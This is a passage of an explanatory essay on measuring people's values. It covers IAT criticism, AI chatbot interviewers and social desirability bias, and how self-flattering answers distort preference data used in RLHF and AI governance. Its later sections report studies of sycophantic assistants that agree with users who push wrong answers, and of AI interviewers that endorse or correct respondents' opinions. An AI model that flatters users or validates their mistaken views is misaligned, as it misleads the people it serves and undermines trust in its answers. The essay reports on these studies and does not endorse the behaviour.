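If people can partly predict and control their scores, the IAT may be measuring the same attitudes as a questionnaire, only less accurately. Ulrich Schimmack, a psychologist and one of the test's main critics, argued this in *The Implicit Association Test at Age 21* (2019). If implicit attitudes were distinct from the ones people report, scores on two implicit measures of racial bias should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on a questionnaire. Schimmack found that few studies had used enough methods to test this. In those that had, a model with one underlying attitude fitted the data at least as well as a model with two.

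In a later article, *The Implicit Association Test*, he estimated that racial preferences account for only about 20% of the variation in scores on the race IAT. The figure was 64% for political orientation, which people are usually willing to report. Self-reports were more valid than the IAT on every subject he examined. But he accepts that researchers can reduce error on sensitive subjects by combining the IAT with other measures. The philosopher Edouard Machery has also questioned whether these tests reveal a distinct kind of attitude.

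Greenwald and other defenders reply that the scores fit together in ways their theory predicts. For example, people who associate themselves with both a group and good things tend to associate the group with good things. Schimmack rejects this as evidence and cites a series of studies concluding that IATs of self-esteem lack validity. This criticism also bears on tests of the moral self-concept, which use a similar design and have had much less scrutiny.

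Defenders also expect implicit and explicit measures to disagree on sensitive subjects, because people misreport their attitudes or don't know them. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to test, because defenders can take close agreement as evidence that the IAT works and weak agreement as evidence that it has found something hidden. In their original article, Greenwald and colleagues acknowledged that the weak correlations in the race experiment didn't support the test's validity, but argued that they didn't count against it either.

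Some recent reviews have moved away from the idea of a hidden attitude. *Reflecting upon Similarities and Differences among the IAT*, published in 2025, notes that "implicit" originally meant that researchers were assessing an attitude indirectly, which doesn't imply that people are unaware of it. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Data from Behavior Analysis on Anti-Black Bias*, from 2026, goes further and describes implicit bias as a pattern of responding shaped by a person's history, "not as a hidden mental construct". Behaviour analysts have long preferred to explain conduct without hidden mental states, so this conclusion is less surprising from them than it would be from the IAT's defenders. Cummins and Hussey, who belong to neither group, warn that even a perfectly precise score wouldn't show what the test measures.

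There is only weak evidence that people have a separate attitude they can't detect in themselves. IAT scores seem to contain some information that self-reports miss, but they could be measuring the same attitude, less distorted by self-presentation.

### Liking something is not the same as valuing it

Even a perfect IAT would measure only what people associate with pleasant words, which can differ from what they would choose. Someone can associate cake with pleasure more than bread and still buy bread every day. Similarly, a respondent might react warmly to the phrase "on my side" and still want an assistant that gives the appointment to whoever needs it most. She would be rejecting her first reaction because of a value she holds, and a survey that recorded only the reaction would miss that value.

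The score also doesn't measure what people would give up. Two respondents could both score 0.35, although one would switch to the impartial assistant for $2 and the other wouldn't switch for $50. A faster response means a stronger association, but nothing in the task makes anyone trade one good for another. Researchers would have to compare the scores with real choices to learn what trade-offs a given score corresponds to, and most of the information about those trade-offs would then come from the choices.

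Tests of the moral self-concept have another problem, because the association they measure may itself be part of a person's self-image. People could be quick to pair "me" with "honest" because they behave honestly, because they care about honesty, or because they have told themselves for years that they are honest. In the last case, the test would measure the same flattering belief it was meant to bypass. In Perugini and Leone's results, the scores predicted conduct, which suggests that they reflect more than this belief, but response speed alone can't show which explanation is right.

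Some newer tasks use whole statements, so they can distinguish "I am honest" from "I want to be honest". In a relational responding task, people answer as if they held a belief and then as if they held the opposite one, and researchers assume that they respond faster when the required answers match what they really believe. Fida (2022) used this approach to study moral disengagement, the excuses people make for breaking their own moral rules. When the analysis included both an implicit and an explicit measure of moral disengagement, only the implicit one was associated with misconduct.

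A version for the AI question could use statements such as "I would keep the appointment even if someone else needed it more". This comes closer to measuring a value than pairing an assistant with pleasant words, because the statement includes what someone else would lose. But a respondent who wrongly believes they would give up the appointment could reject the statement just as quickly as someone who would give it up.

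## Are people more candid with an AI interviewer?

Interviewers can question a respondent's answer, while survey researchers normally have to accept it. If a respondent says she would give up the clinic appointment, the interviewer can ask what happened the last time she and a stranger wanted the same thing, and her reply may show both of them that her first answer overstated her generosity. But trained interviewers are expensive, and respondents may want to impress them. An AI interviewer, a language model that asks open questions and writes follow-ups based on the answers, could lower the cost and leave respondents with no person to impress. AI developers already use such interviews to find out what people want from their models.

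### How the interview works

*Conversations at Scale* (Geiecke and Jaravel, 2025) describes an open-source platform that interviews people by text chat. At each turn, a language model receives a prompt (written instructions) and the conversation so far, and generates the next question.

The prompt first gives the model the role of a professor who specializes in interviewing. It then sets out a topic guide, with the subject, a fixed opening question and a limit of about 30 questions. Geiecke and Jaravel drew the general rules that follow from a book on qualitative research by the sociologists Mario Small and Jessica Calarco. The model should let respondents bring up topics themselves, ask one question at a time, and never suggest an answer, "not even a broad theme". The prompt ends with codes the model can send to close the chat, for example when the interview is over or a respondent writes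 something legally or ethically problematic.

Two of the rules bear directly on values. The model must collect "palpable evidence" by asking about specific events, people and situations, and show "cognitive empathy" by asking why respondents hold their views and where those views came from. On the AI question, it might follow the first rule by asking about the last time the respondent and someone else needed the same thing, and the second by asking why equal treatment matters to the respondent.

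Another copy of the model then turns the transcripts into data. For each transcript, it answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether the respondent mentions a particular source of meaning in life, and justifies the answer in a sentence. Geiecke and Jaravel found that the model's labels correlated with those of human coders 84% as strongly as two human coders' labels correlated with each other. This coding can't correct a flattering answer, so if a respondent wrongly says she wants an impartial assistant, even an accurate coder will record that she wants one.

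AI interviewers don't always follow their instructions. Austin, Hohe and colleagues (2025), in *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys*, found that the AI broke at least one rule in about half of their interviews. Most often, it asked two things at once, and only a little over 60% of respondents then answered both. More worryingly, it seemed to correct respondents in about 6% of interviews and to object to their opinions in about 5%, although many of the apparent objections were harmless requests for examples.

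Other AI interviewers are too passive. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026), an off-the-shelf voice model interviewed 15 university students about their use of AI. It asked for an example or more detail in only 5% of its turns, and in 27% it just acknowledged the last answer.

These systems ran on models from 2025 or earlier. Current models may follow instructions better, but a newer model isn't always a better interviewer. Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Conversational Interviewing*, tried replacing GPT-4o with the newly released GPT-5 before their main study. With the prompts written for GPT-4o, GPT-5 lost focus and asked too many questions, so they went back to GPT-4o.

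### Good interviews and long answers

Geiecke and Jaravel asked sociology PhD students to grade 20 AI interviews against what a human expert could have achieved in the same text chat. On a scale where 1 is the worst expert, 3 an average one and 5 the best, the AI averaged 2.95. They later had PhD students and recent graduates conduct interviews as well. A new group of graders compared all the transcripts with what a top expert could have done, without knowing which kind of interview each transcript came from.

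| Kind of interview | Grade compared with an expert in a text chat | Grade compared with an expert face to face |
|---|---|---|
| Human, face to face | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Human, text chat | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| AI, text chat | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| AI, voice | 3.9 | 3.4 |

Each average comes from only 15 to 17 grades, so the AI's lead over the humans in text chat could be due to chance. The grades also measure how well the interviewer did, and graders could not know whether a respondent was telling the truth. A detailed and moving account of giving up an appointment could earn the interviewer a 5 even if the respondent made it up.

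AI interviewers get people to write more. In AI interviews with 466 Americans about what gives their lives meaning, respondents wrote 142% more words than people who answered in open text boxes. Austin and colleagues compared an AI interviewer with a single fixed question, "Why do you hold this position on this issue?" People interviewed by the AI wrote more than twice as many words and gave about 0.7 more reasons per issue.

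Some of this increase comes from asking more questions. Geiecke and Jaravel cite a study by Cuevas and colleagues that compared an AI interviewer with a program that asked the same follow-up questions whatever people said. Respondents preferred the AI, but their answers to it were no richer on the researchers' measures. Richer answers also aren't necessarily more honest, since people can add detail to a flattering story as easily as to a true one.

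### More candid than with whom?

The claim that people open up to machines can refer to several comparisons. If an AI replaces a human interviewer, respondents no longer face somebody who might judge them. An AI that replaces a web form gives them a conversational partner that reacts to what they write. Researchers can also keep the interviewer the same and change only whether respondents believe it is a machine or a person.

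In the running example, 20 of the 60 people who want a partial assistant deny it. Suppose those 20 deny it on a web form, while 30 deny it to a human interviewer and 23 to a chatty AI. The AI gets seven more honest answers than the human interviewer and three fewer than the form, so researchers could correctly report that people are more candid with an AI or less candid, depending on the comparison. If the 20 who deny it on the form are protecting their self-image, replacing the human interviewer with a machine may not make them more candid.

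Most evidence comparing AI with human interviewers is what people say about the experience. Geiecke and Jaravel ran 422 interviews in the week before the 2024 French legislative election, and respondents who preferred the AI to a human often said that it didn't judge them. Five of Zhang and colleagues' 15 participants also felt more comfortable or more willing to share because nobody seemed to be observing or evaluating them. A researcher was in fact on the video call, sharing the screen and taking notes, so their sense of privacy seems to have come from having no human face in front of them.

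An earlier small study by Wuttke and others compared AI and human interviewers directly, which could have made it a better test. But student monitors oversaw the AI conversations, so the study provides little evidence on whether removing the human interviewer reduces social desirability bias.

The best-known test of whether people are more candid when they believe the interviewer is a computer predates modern language models. In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Gale Lucas and colleagues had people talk about themselves to an animated character on a screen. They told some participants that a computer controlled the character and others that a person did. Those who believed it was a computer reported less fear of disclosing personal information and scored lower on impression management. They also showed sadness more intensely, and observers rated them as more willing to disclose.

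This is good evidence that believing in a human audience makes people more guarded, since the character was the same for both groups. We can learn little from it about self-image, though, and the researchers had no record of whether the answers were true. People today may also find a computer interviewer less reassuring if they assume a company stores the conversation and its staff may read it.

A good study of older survey technology checked people's answers against university records. In *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys*, Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau (2008) randomly assigned recent university graduates to a human telephone interviewer, an automated telephone system or a web questionnaire, and asked about their academic experience. The graduates reported sensitive information more often and more accurately on the web than to the human interviewer, and the automated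 system fell in between.

Removing the human interviewer therefore helped, and the silent form helped most. But an automated telephone system from 2008 couldn't hold a conversation, so the result may not carry over to language models. None of the studies of AI interviewers described here checks sensitive answers against records.

### What the recent studies measured

Two other experiments often come up in discussions of AI interviewing. *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (Barari, Angbazo and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot with 1,800 people, and *AI Telephone Surveying* (Leybzon, Gillen and colleagues, 2025) piloted an AI that conducts surveys by phone. The table compares them with the other recent studies.

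| Study | Comparison | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Barari and colleagues | A chatbot survey with and without AI follow-ups | Detail of answers, accuracy of coding, dropout, satisfaction |
| Wuttke and colleagues | AI interviews by voice, by text or by the respondent's choice, followed by an ordinary survey | Ratings, length, dropout, topics and arguments |
| Leybzon and colleagues | Two versions of a telephone AI, and a long and a short questionnaire | Completion, ratings, stated comfort |
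| Zhang and colleagues | None | The AI's behaviour, and what participants said about it |
| Austin and colleagues | AI follow-ups, a fixed follow-up question or none | Length, number of reasons, changes of opinion |

In Barari and colleagues' experiment, follow-up questions made answers about national problems and the economy more specific and better explained. They also lengthened the average survey from three minutes to six, and slightly more people dropped out after the first follow-up. None of these outcomes measures candour, and most respondents probably had little to hide because the questions were about politics, news sources and occupations.

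Wuttke and colleagues interviewed people in Germany about migration, a more sensitive topic. Respondents spoke about 609 words on average in voice interviews and typed about 300 in text interviews. Most said the conversation captured their views better than the ordinary survey did, but many would still rather take an ordinary survey next time. The study had no human interviewers for comparison. Only 571 of the 1,039 people randomly assigned remained in the analysis, partly because interview and survey records couldn't be matched and partly because people assigned to voice interviews dropped out.

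The telephone pilot did include questions about sensitive subjects such as crime and personal finances. In the pilot's second round, the AI called 104 members of a survey panel. Of the 70 who answered, 29 hung up during the introduction, which identified the caller as an AI, and 30 finished the survey. Researchers later reached 24 participants for a follow-up survey. Most said they were at least as comfortable with the AI as with a human interviewer, including six who said they were more comfortable with the AI.

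These figures are weak evidence even about comfort, because people who disliked talking to an AI could hang up before the questions began. A human interviewer also conducted the follow-up survey, and some people may have been reluctant to tell a human that they would rather talk to a machine. Employees of the company that built the AI helped write the study. Leybzon and colleagues also noticed a few people giving the same answer to a series of questions without listening to them, and suggest that people may feel freer to do this when no human is listening.

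Zhang and colleagues found signs of the same trade-off. One participant said of the AI, "I just didn't feel the need to delve deeper". If this reaction is common, an AI interviewer could make people more willing to admit a selfish wish but less willing to explain it. Someone might honestly reply "I'd want the appointment" without saying whether they would feel differently if the other patient were a child.

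### What the interviewer adds

An AI interviewer can also introduce distortions that a form doesn't. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (Tirumala, Jain and colleagues, 2025) summarizes a 2022 study by Rhim and colleagues in which a more conversational chatbot got people to disclose more about themselves but slightly increased social desirability bias. As a chatbot becomes more like a person, respondents may tell it more and also start to care how they come across. Someone could write at length about their fears, family and job while still describing themselves as kinder than they are, so researchers can't treat the amount people disclose as a measure of honesty.

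Respondents may also adapt their self-presentation to what they think an AI favors. *AI Assessment Changes Human Behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports a series of experiments in which people who expected an AI to assess them emphasized their analytical qualities and played down intuition and emotion. They seemed to assume that an AI would value analysis more. In Paulhus's terms, this self-flattery is agentic (I am capable) rather than communal (I am kind).

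People may treat a research interview like an assessment. Several of Zhang and colleagues' participants brought up AI job interviews unprompted, even though the researchers had said there were no right answers. On the AI question, a respondent who wants to seem rational might recommend a consistent rule, such as always giving the appointment to the patient with the greatest need. That answer sounds just as impartial as one meant to seem kind, so the researchers couldn't tell from the transcript which audience she had in mind.

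Politeness could be a larger problem. The AI in Zhang and colleagues' study praised people's contributions, which may encourage them to say more, but it also endorsed their opinions. When a participant suggested that companies could use AI to train new employees, the AI replied that this could speed up learning and improve accuracy. On the AI question, a respondent might say that the assistant should help whoever needs the appointment most, and the interviewer might call this a thoughtful and generous view. If she then changed her answer, she would have to give up a flattering self-description that the interviewer had confirmed. None of these studies tested whether praise makes people reluctant to change their answers. Zhang and colleagues recommend that an AI praise the effort people put into an answer and stay neutral on their position.

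Barari and colleagues found that people readily accept an AI's interpretation of what they have said. Their chatbot sorted some answers into categories and asked respondents to confirm its choice. When it assigned a reason for someone's view of the economy, the respondent confirmed it 96% of the time, but human coders agreed only 67% of the time. When respondents could instead say that no category fitted, fewer than 5% did so, whereas coders chose that option in 10% to 40% of their classifications. Some of the gap may arise because respondents know better than coders what they meant, but Barari and colleagues attribute much of it to acquiescence, the tendency to say yes.

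If people let an AI misdescribe their reasons for worrying about the economy, they would probably be even less inclined to correct a description that flatters them. An interviewer that asks "So fairness is important to you, is that right?" will get a yes from many people who would take the appointment. Geiecke and Jaravel's rule against suggesting answers excludes such questions, but a summary at the end of an interview can also suggest a flattering answer.

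### Does being interviewed change opinions?

Austin and colleagues tested whether an interview changes the opinions it is supposed to measure. They asked 2,243 Americans whether undocumented immigrants should have a way to stay legally and whether higher tariffs would be good for the country. One group only rated their agreement, another gave a rating and then answered the fixed "why" question, and others had a short AI interview either before or after giving their rating. Another group had only the interview. Everyone rated their agreement at the end of the survey.

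People who had the AI interview after their first rating were more likely to change it later than people who had no follow-up, by 13 percentage points for immigration and 8 for tariffs. For people who got the fixed question instead, the differences from no follow-up were 6 and 3 points. The changes tended to move people further from the middle of the seven-point scale, by an average of 0.064 points for immigration and 0.045 for tariffs. That is roughly the same as 5 or 6 people in 100 moving one step towards an extreme while nobody else moves.

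The fixed question produced similar estimates, 0.057 and 0.024, but they were too imprecise to rule out zero effect. Explaining an opinion may therefore matter more than whether an AI asks for the explanation. People may find a view more convincing after listing reasons for it.

The interview had a larger effect when it came before the first rating. Discussing immigration with the AI raised support for legal status by 0.35 points on the seven-point scale, while discussing tariffs had no such effect. Immigration invites moral arguments more than tariffs do, so people may have persuaded themselves to give the answer that sounded more humane. But the experiment covered only two issues, and people could equally have reconsidered and reached an answer they would stand by. The researchers also introduced this rating differently, asking people for a summary "now that you have discussed this and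 thought it through".

Austin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say whether the answer before or after an interview is the true attitude. The problem is worse for the AI question, because many people will be considering it for the first time. An interview might help someone discover that they want an impartial assistant, or might lead them to construct a preference they will forget by the following week. Asking again a few weeks later would help tell which had happened.

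### Asking what happened and asking why

A follow-up question can make self-flattery harder if it asks about experience, or easier if it invites speculation. Most people have never had an AI assistant compete with a stranger for an appointment, so they can only speculate about it. But they have probably taken the last seat on a train or kept quiet about a mistake in their favour, and can recall what they did. The economist Truman Bewley, whom Geiecke and Jaravel quote, advises interviewers to avoid abstractions because they lead from experience to "speculations that may reflect only passing thoughts".

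Asking people about past choices could also correct their mistakes about themselves. Daryl Bem proposed that people learn about their own values partly by observing their behaviour. If so, a respondent who describes herself as generous but remembers several occasions when she put herself first has evidence against her description. A list experiment or a coin flip can't give her that evidence. Of the 20 people in the example who deny wanting a partial assistant, those who sincerely believe they would give up the appointment might learn the most from a conversation about their past choices.

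The wording of a question affects how freely people can choose which memory to report. If the interviewer asks "Can you offer an example?", a respondent can pick the day she gave up her seat. Asking "What happened the last time?" gives her less choice, although she may still forget an embarrassing occasion. What she did is also only a clue to what she values, since she may have kept her seat because she was ill, or regretted it afterwards.

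A question that exposes a contradiction can also make people defensive. The doctoral student who threw her sherry at a friend had just heard him contradict her flattering prediction about herself. In their prompt, Geiecke and Jaravel instruct the AI not to provoke a defensive reaction. This is sensible for keeping people talking, but an AI that follows the instruction closely may avoid the question that would reveal the contradiction. They also instruct the AI to evaluate how consistent people's views are, and a respondent who notices this may try to make her later answers fit her first.

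One solution is to ask about past choices before asking for a principle. The respondent would then describe what happened with the train seat before she had stated a view on fairness that she needed to defend. Austin and colleagues point out that people often search their memories for support once they have stated an opinion, so the order could matter. Asking about choices first could also create a new bias, because someone who has just admitted to being selfish might make up for it by asking for a saintly assistant.

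Asking for reasons is riskier because a question like "Why is this important to you?" encourages respondents to present their answers as part of an admirable outlook, and they may believe their explanations more after giving them. People also seem to offer opinions more readily than experiences. When Wuttke and colleagues classified the arguments in their interviews about migration, claims and evaluations made up 51% to 58% of them, depending on which party respondents supported, while personal anecdotes made up 9% to 11%. An interviewer that rarely asks for examples, like the one in Zhang and colleagues' study, could therefore collect a lot of moral reasoning but very little information about how people behave.

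Researchers can still learn things from people's reasons that they can't learn from a bare choice. In one of Wuttke and colleagues' hypothetical examples, a woman reveals under questioning that her opinion on immigration is a norm she absorbed from her family and has never really thought about. On the AI question, a respondent who says "that's just how I was raised" and one who describes a relative waiting months for treatment may both want an impartial assistant, but the second has probably thought more about what they would have to give up to have one. A respondent who can't explain why she wants it may also be giving the answer she thinks is proper.

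Geiecke and Jaravel describe a study by Chopra and Haaland in which what people said in AI interviews about investing in shares predicted their choices in another survey months later. But people have less reason to flatter themselves about why they don't own shares than about how they treat strangers. A study of values could randomly assign people to follow-up questions about past choices, follow-up questions about reasons, or no follow-ups, and then see which group's answers best match how its members set up a real assistant.

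### Privacy and saying too much

If people are more open with an AI, they may also reveal more than they should. In *Disclose with Care*, Li, Xiao and Li (2026) had a chatbot interview 188 people about using AI to prepare for or take part in job interviews, including whether they had hidden doing so. One group submitted their transcripts unchanged, and another could edit them first. A third could edit them with the help of an AI that highlighted identifying details, such as names, dates and employers, and offered to replace them with a placeholder or something vaguer.

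The AI's suggestions reduced the number of identifying details by 41%. People who edited without help ended up with 2.6% more, because some added information while editing. Yet both groups felt equally in control of their privacy and equally confident about what they had shared. Their comfort didn't match how exposed they were, as with the participants who felt unobserved while a researcher was on the call.

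Li and colleagues' experiment shows that people leave in details they readily remove when somebody points them out. The researchers take their results as confirmation that people over-disclose to chatbots, but the experiment doesn't show that a chatbot causes people to leave these details in, because nobody answered the same questions on a form or to a human interviewer.

Removing details after the interview protects people from later readers, but it can't make them candid if they didn't trust the interviewer. Wuttke and colleagues recommend telling respondents beforehand what the researchers will store, whether humans will read the transcripts, and which outside companies will process them and in which countries. Some people will probably become more guarded as a result, much as randomized response made some people more suspicious. But if respondents are frank only because they think nobody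 will read their answers, the researchers are relying on a misunderstanding.

Letting people revise a transcript also gives them another chance to improve their image. Participants who edited without help changed only 24 messages, but they replaced their original answer in three of them and added something new in seven. Participants who edited with the AI's help changed 148 messages and did neither. Nearly all of the edits replaced a detail with a placeholder or a more general phrase.

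This matters for questions about past choices, because the details that make a story convincing can also identify the person telling it. A respondent who admits taking an appointment that someone else needed more might name the clinic, the month and the neighbour who missed out. Researchers studying her values need to know what she took, how missing it affected the neighbour and whether she would do it again, but they could replace the names and dates without losing this information.

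## What changes when the answers are used to train or govern an AI system?

A survey that understates how many people want an assistant that favors them misinforms its readers. If a developer trains an assistant on the same answers, the assistant will give away clinic appointments that most of its users wanted to keep. Developers collect preference data in several forms, and self-image can affect each differently.

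| Kind of preference data | What people provide | How self-image can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise ratings | A choice between two replies from a model | Raters may pick the reply a good person would approve of |
| Written instructions | A description of how an assistant should behave | Writing down a fine principle costs nothing |
| Surveys on model rules | Answers to direct questions | People may give the answer they think is proper |
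| Public deliberation | Statements that other participants read and vote on | People may support whatever sounds admirable, with an audience as a further reason |
| AI interviews about values | A conversation, which a model condenses into values | Questions about reasons invite people to justify themselves |

### How a bias in ratings can grow

Many language models learn from pairwise ratings through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). As Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain, a rater sees two replies to the same request and picks the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, which gives every reply a score, so that the scores predict people's choices:

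probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Finally, they train the language model to produce replies with high scores, while limiting how far it moves from its original behaviour.

The last step can magnify a bias. Suppose 100 people compare a reply that books the clinic appointment with one that leaves it for someone else. As before, 60 prefer booking but only 40 say so. The reply that leaves the appointment scores 0.41 higher, whereas honest ratings would have put it 0.41 lower. If the model starts out equally likely to give either reply, and training multiplies differences in score by five, it will book the appointment 12% of the time, compared with 88% if the ratings had been honest.

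Some developers treat disagreement among raters as noise and replace a split vote with the majority's choice. The 40 people who asked for the appointment would then have no influence. But a bias does less damage if it doesn't change which reply wins. If 90 people wanted the appointment and a third of them denied it, 60 would still choose booking, and the majority's choice would be correct.

When there are more than two possible replies, Halpern and colleagues show that under ideal conditions the scores rank them as a Borda count would. This voting rule ranks each option by how often people prefer it to a randomly drawn alternative, so it favours replies that most people find acceptable over replies that divide them. A reply that just offers the clinic's phone number could rank first, partly because nobody has to feel selfish for choosing it.

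Raters are in a similar position to respondents in a conjoint study, because replies differ in length, tone and accuracy, so a selfish preference may not stand out. But the reply a rater picks doesn't usually affect them. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) also point out in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* that a comparison doesn't let people separate what they want for themselves from what they think is good for the public. A rater who picks the impartial reply may be protecting their self-image or sincerely answering as a citizen.

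### What people ask for in writing

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale studied instructions that 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries had written for PRISM, a dataset other researchers had collected. Participants were told to imagine a set of core principles that an AI model would always try to follow, and to describe in two to five sentences how the model should behave and what they didn't want to see. Their answers averaged 40 words.

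One researcher read all the answers and recorded which values each person wanted or rejected, using an adapted version of an existing list of values. A second researcher independently coded a tenth of the answers. The two agreed only moderately (Cohen's kappa was 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so the percentages are approximate.

Truthfulness was the most popular value, appearing in 49% of the answers, while most others appeared in fewer than a quarter. People meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted claims with sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted the model to express unpopular views. People also openly disagreed about how human a model should seem and how strict its safety rules should be.

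This question is as open to moralized self-presentation as any direct question. It asks for principles without mentioning what the writer might have to give up for them, and few people would write that they want a model to flatter them. Still, accurate answers from a model are useful to the user, so many of the 49% were probably sincere. The other 51% may also care about truthfulness, since people wrote only what came to mind first.

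Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale argue that current training methods must be failing to identify what people want, because models from well-funded companies keep making things up. But developers may know that users want accuracy and still find it hard to achieve.

Surveys on AI policy have a similar problem. In the first round of the Anthropic Public Record survey, Anthropic asked 52,000 Americans about their hopes and concerns. On most questions, it found broad agreement across political parties, regions and levels of education. Respondents may really agree, or they may share an idea of the proper answer.

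Public deliberation adds an audience. In Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 project to write principles for a model with the public's help, participants submitted statements and voted on one another's. The organizers looked for statements with support across different groups. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman complain in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) that this process favours vague statements, such as "the AI should always do the right thing". Voting for that statement makes nobody look bad, but it doesn't help an assistant decide what to do in a particular case.

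### Choosing instead of explaining

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested whether people tell an AI more about their preferences by making choices or by writing instructions. The 267 participants chose between two lotteries in each of 13 problems. Each then wrote a prompt describing how they liked to choose. They could see their earlier choices while writing, and they later made choices in 13 new problems.

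The researchers gave one copy of the model Claude Opus 4.5 a participant's first 13 choices and another copy the participant's prompt. Each copy then predicted the participant's new choices. Participants had a reason to write good prompts because their bonus could depend on a lottery that the AI picked for them.

| What the AI knew about the participant | Choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
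| Nothing | 65% |
| Two choices from easy problems | 68% |
| The participant's own prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that an AI wrote from the participant's 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

Two choices from harder problems were enough to match the written prompt. The advantage of using all 13 choices was real but small, at less than half a problem per person. Choices worked better for 46% of participants and prompts for 28%, with the rest tied. Participants were also poor judges of which worked better for them. When asked to decide which copy should act for them, 56% picked the more accurate one, excluding ties, which is not clearly better than chance.

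The gap seems to arise largely because people find it hard to put their preferences into words. Participants' prompts averaged 239 characters, compared with 1,546 for the AI's, and the AI's prompts predicted about as well as the choices themselves. The preferences could therefore be described in words, but most participants didn't manage to do so. Choices had a larger advantage for people who didn't follow the standard economic theory of risk, such as those who preferred a sure prize in one problem but took the gamble in another that the theory treats as equivalent. Such preferences may be harder to describe.

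This gap is not evidence about whether people distort their answers to look moral. Preferring a safe lottery doesn't make anyone look kind or selfish, and participants who misdescribed themselves could lose money. The gap would exist even if everyone were candid. Ellis and Huang leave social desirability bias to future research, but note that when such biases make people's words differ from their choices, it may be unclear which an AI's predictions should match.

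They also gave models both kinds of information and looked at cases where the two pointed to different lotteries. In those cases, Claude followed the written prompt 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49%. Suppose the same happened with a user who writes "treat everyone equally" but keeps choosing the partial assistant. Whether the assistant followed her words or her choices would then depend partly on which model the developer had used.

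### Do people reward the truthfulness they ask for?

Flattery is a good test of whether people's stated wishes match their ratings, because people say they want truthful models and developers can see which replies people rate highly. Researchers call a model sycophantic if it tends to agree with users and flatter them, even when the users are wrong.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave a model different instructions to create four versions of an assistant. On factual questions where a user repeatedly pushed a wrong answer, the "objective" version ended with the right answer 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the ordinary version, which had no special instructions, and 9% for the most sycophantic one. They then had 200 people discuss three policy questions with one of the versions. On a five-point scale, the objective version averaged 3.8 for satisfaction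 and 3.7 for trust, while the ordinary version averaged 4.4 and 4.3.

Two other studies also found that people like sycophantic answers. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated these answers 9% higher in quality, both in imagined situations and in live conversations. The paper concludes that people prefer unconditional validation. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were more likely than the other participants to say that their assistant understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

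Naveed and Fain contrast their ratings with the finding that people ask for truthfulness more than anything else, but the two results come from different samples. Even if both results came from the same 100 people, with 49 asking for truthfulness and 55 choosing the sycophantic assistant, as few as four might have done both. The participants were also discussing matters of opinion, such as a four-day working week, so there were no correct answers to reward. The objective assistant may also have seemed cold, and Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of disagreement from the effect of tone.

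People don't always want more flattery, either. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make decisions about investments, sharing money and other subjects, some with advice from a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument if it supported the user's leaning. When they increased this gap to 59 points, people found the chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. People were also slightly less willing to use it again, in a choice with real consequences, though the evidence for this is weaker. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already flatter people about as much as they like. This fits Naveed and Fain's ratings, in which the two sycophantic versions did no better than the ordinary one.

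Raters may also have good reasons to reward agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) finds that, across three collections of ratings, the preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average. But ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate.

When people ask for one thing but rate another highly, self-image could be distorting either the request or the rating. Some people may say they want the truth because it sounds admirable, when they would rather have reassurance. Others may want the truth but fail to recognize flattery, because a reply that says they are right seems accurate to them. For the second group, the written request is a better guide to what they want than the rating.

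That reverses the usual reason for trusting choices over words. In a real choice about the appointment, people have to give something up to pick the flattering answer. When they rate two replies, the flattering one is pleasant and has no downside they can see, so self-image can influence the rating more than it can influence the request.

Researchers could distinguish the two groups by asking people what they want, having them rate unlabelled replies, and then revealing which replies were wrong. People who wanted the truth should lower their ratings of the wrong ones, although some might do so just to seem consistent with what they said. None of the experiments described here used this method.

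### Turning interviews into values

Klingefjord and colleagues developed Moral Graph Elicitation, a method for getting more specific guidance from people than vague principles provide. They define a value as a set of things a person pays attention to when making a choice and cares about for their own sake. For someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend, whether it allows an intimate conversation counts as a value, but whether it is open does not.

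The method works as follows:

1. A participant picks a difficult request that a chatbot might receive, such as one from a parent whose son refuses to do his homework. GPT-4 asks what the chatbot should consider when it replies.
2. If the participant answers with a slogan or a rule, GPT-4 asks what good it serves, when the participant has lived by it, or whom they admire for living by it.
3. GPT-4 condenses the conversation into a "values card", which lists what to pay attention to. The participant can edit the card until they are satisfied.
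4. GPT-4 writes stories in which someone moves from one card's value to another's, and participants say whether that person became wiser.
5. If most participants agree, the researchers draw an arrow from the first card to the second for that type of situation. The result is the moral graph.

An algorithm called PageRank then uses the arrows to find the cards with the most support, both direct and indirect. If people consider B wiser than A and C wiser than B, the votes for B also count towards C. In a trial with 500 Americans, the method produced 85 values and 100 arrows, and 89% of participants felt well represented.

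Klingefjord and colleagues suggest that the cards are somewhat harder to fake than ordinary statements, because people learn what a value involves by living by it. They limit this claim to well-meaning participants, such as those who repeat a slogan they haven't thought much about. As evidence, they report that people whose first message sounded ideological were just as likely as others to feel that their values expressed what they cared about. But people may like a card because it flatters them, so their approval doesn't show that it is accurate.

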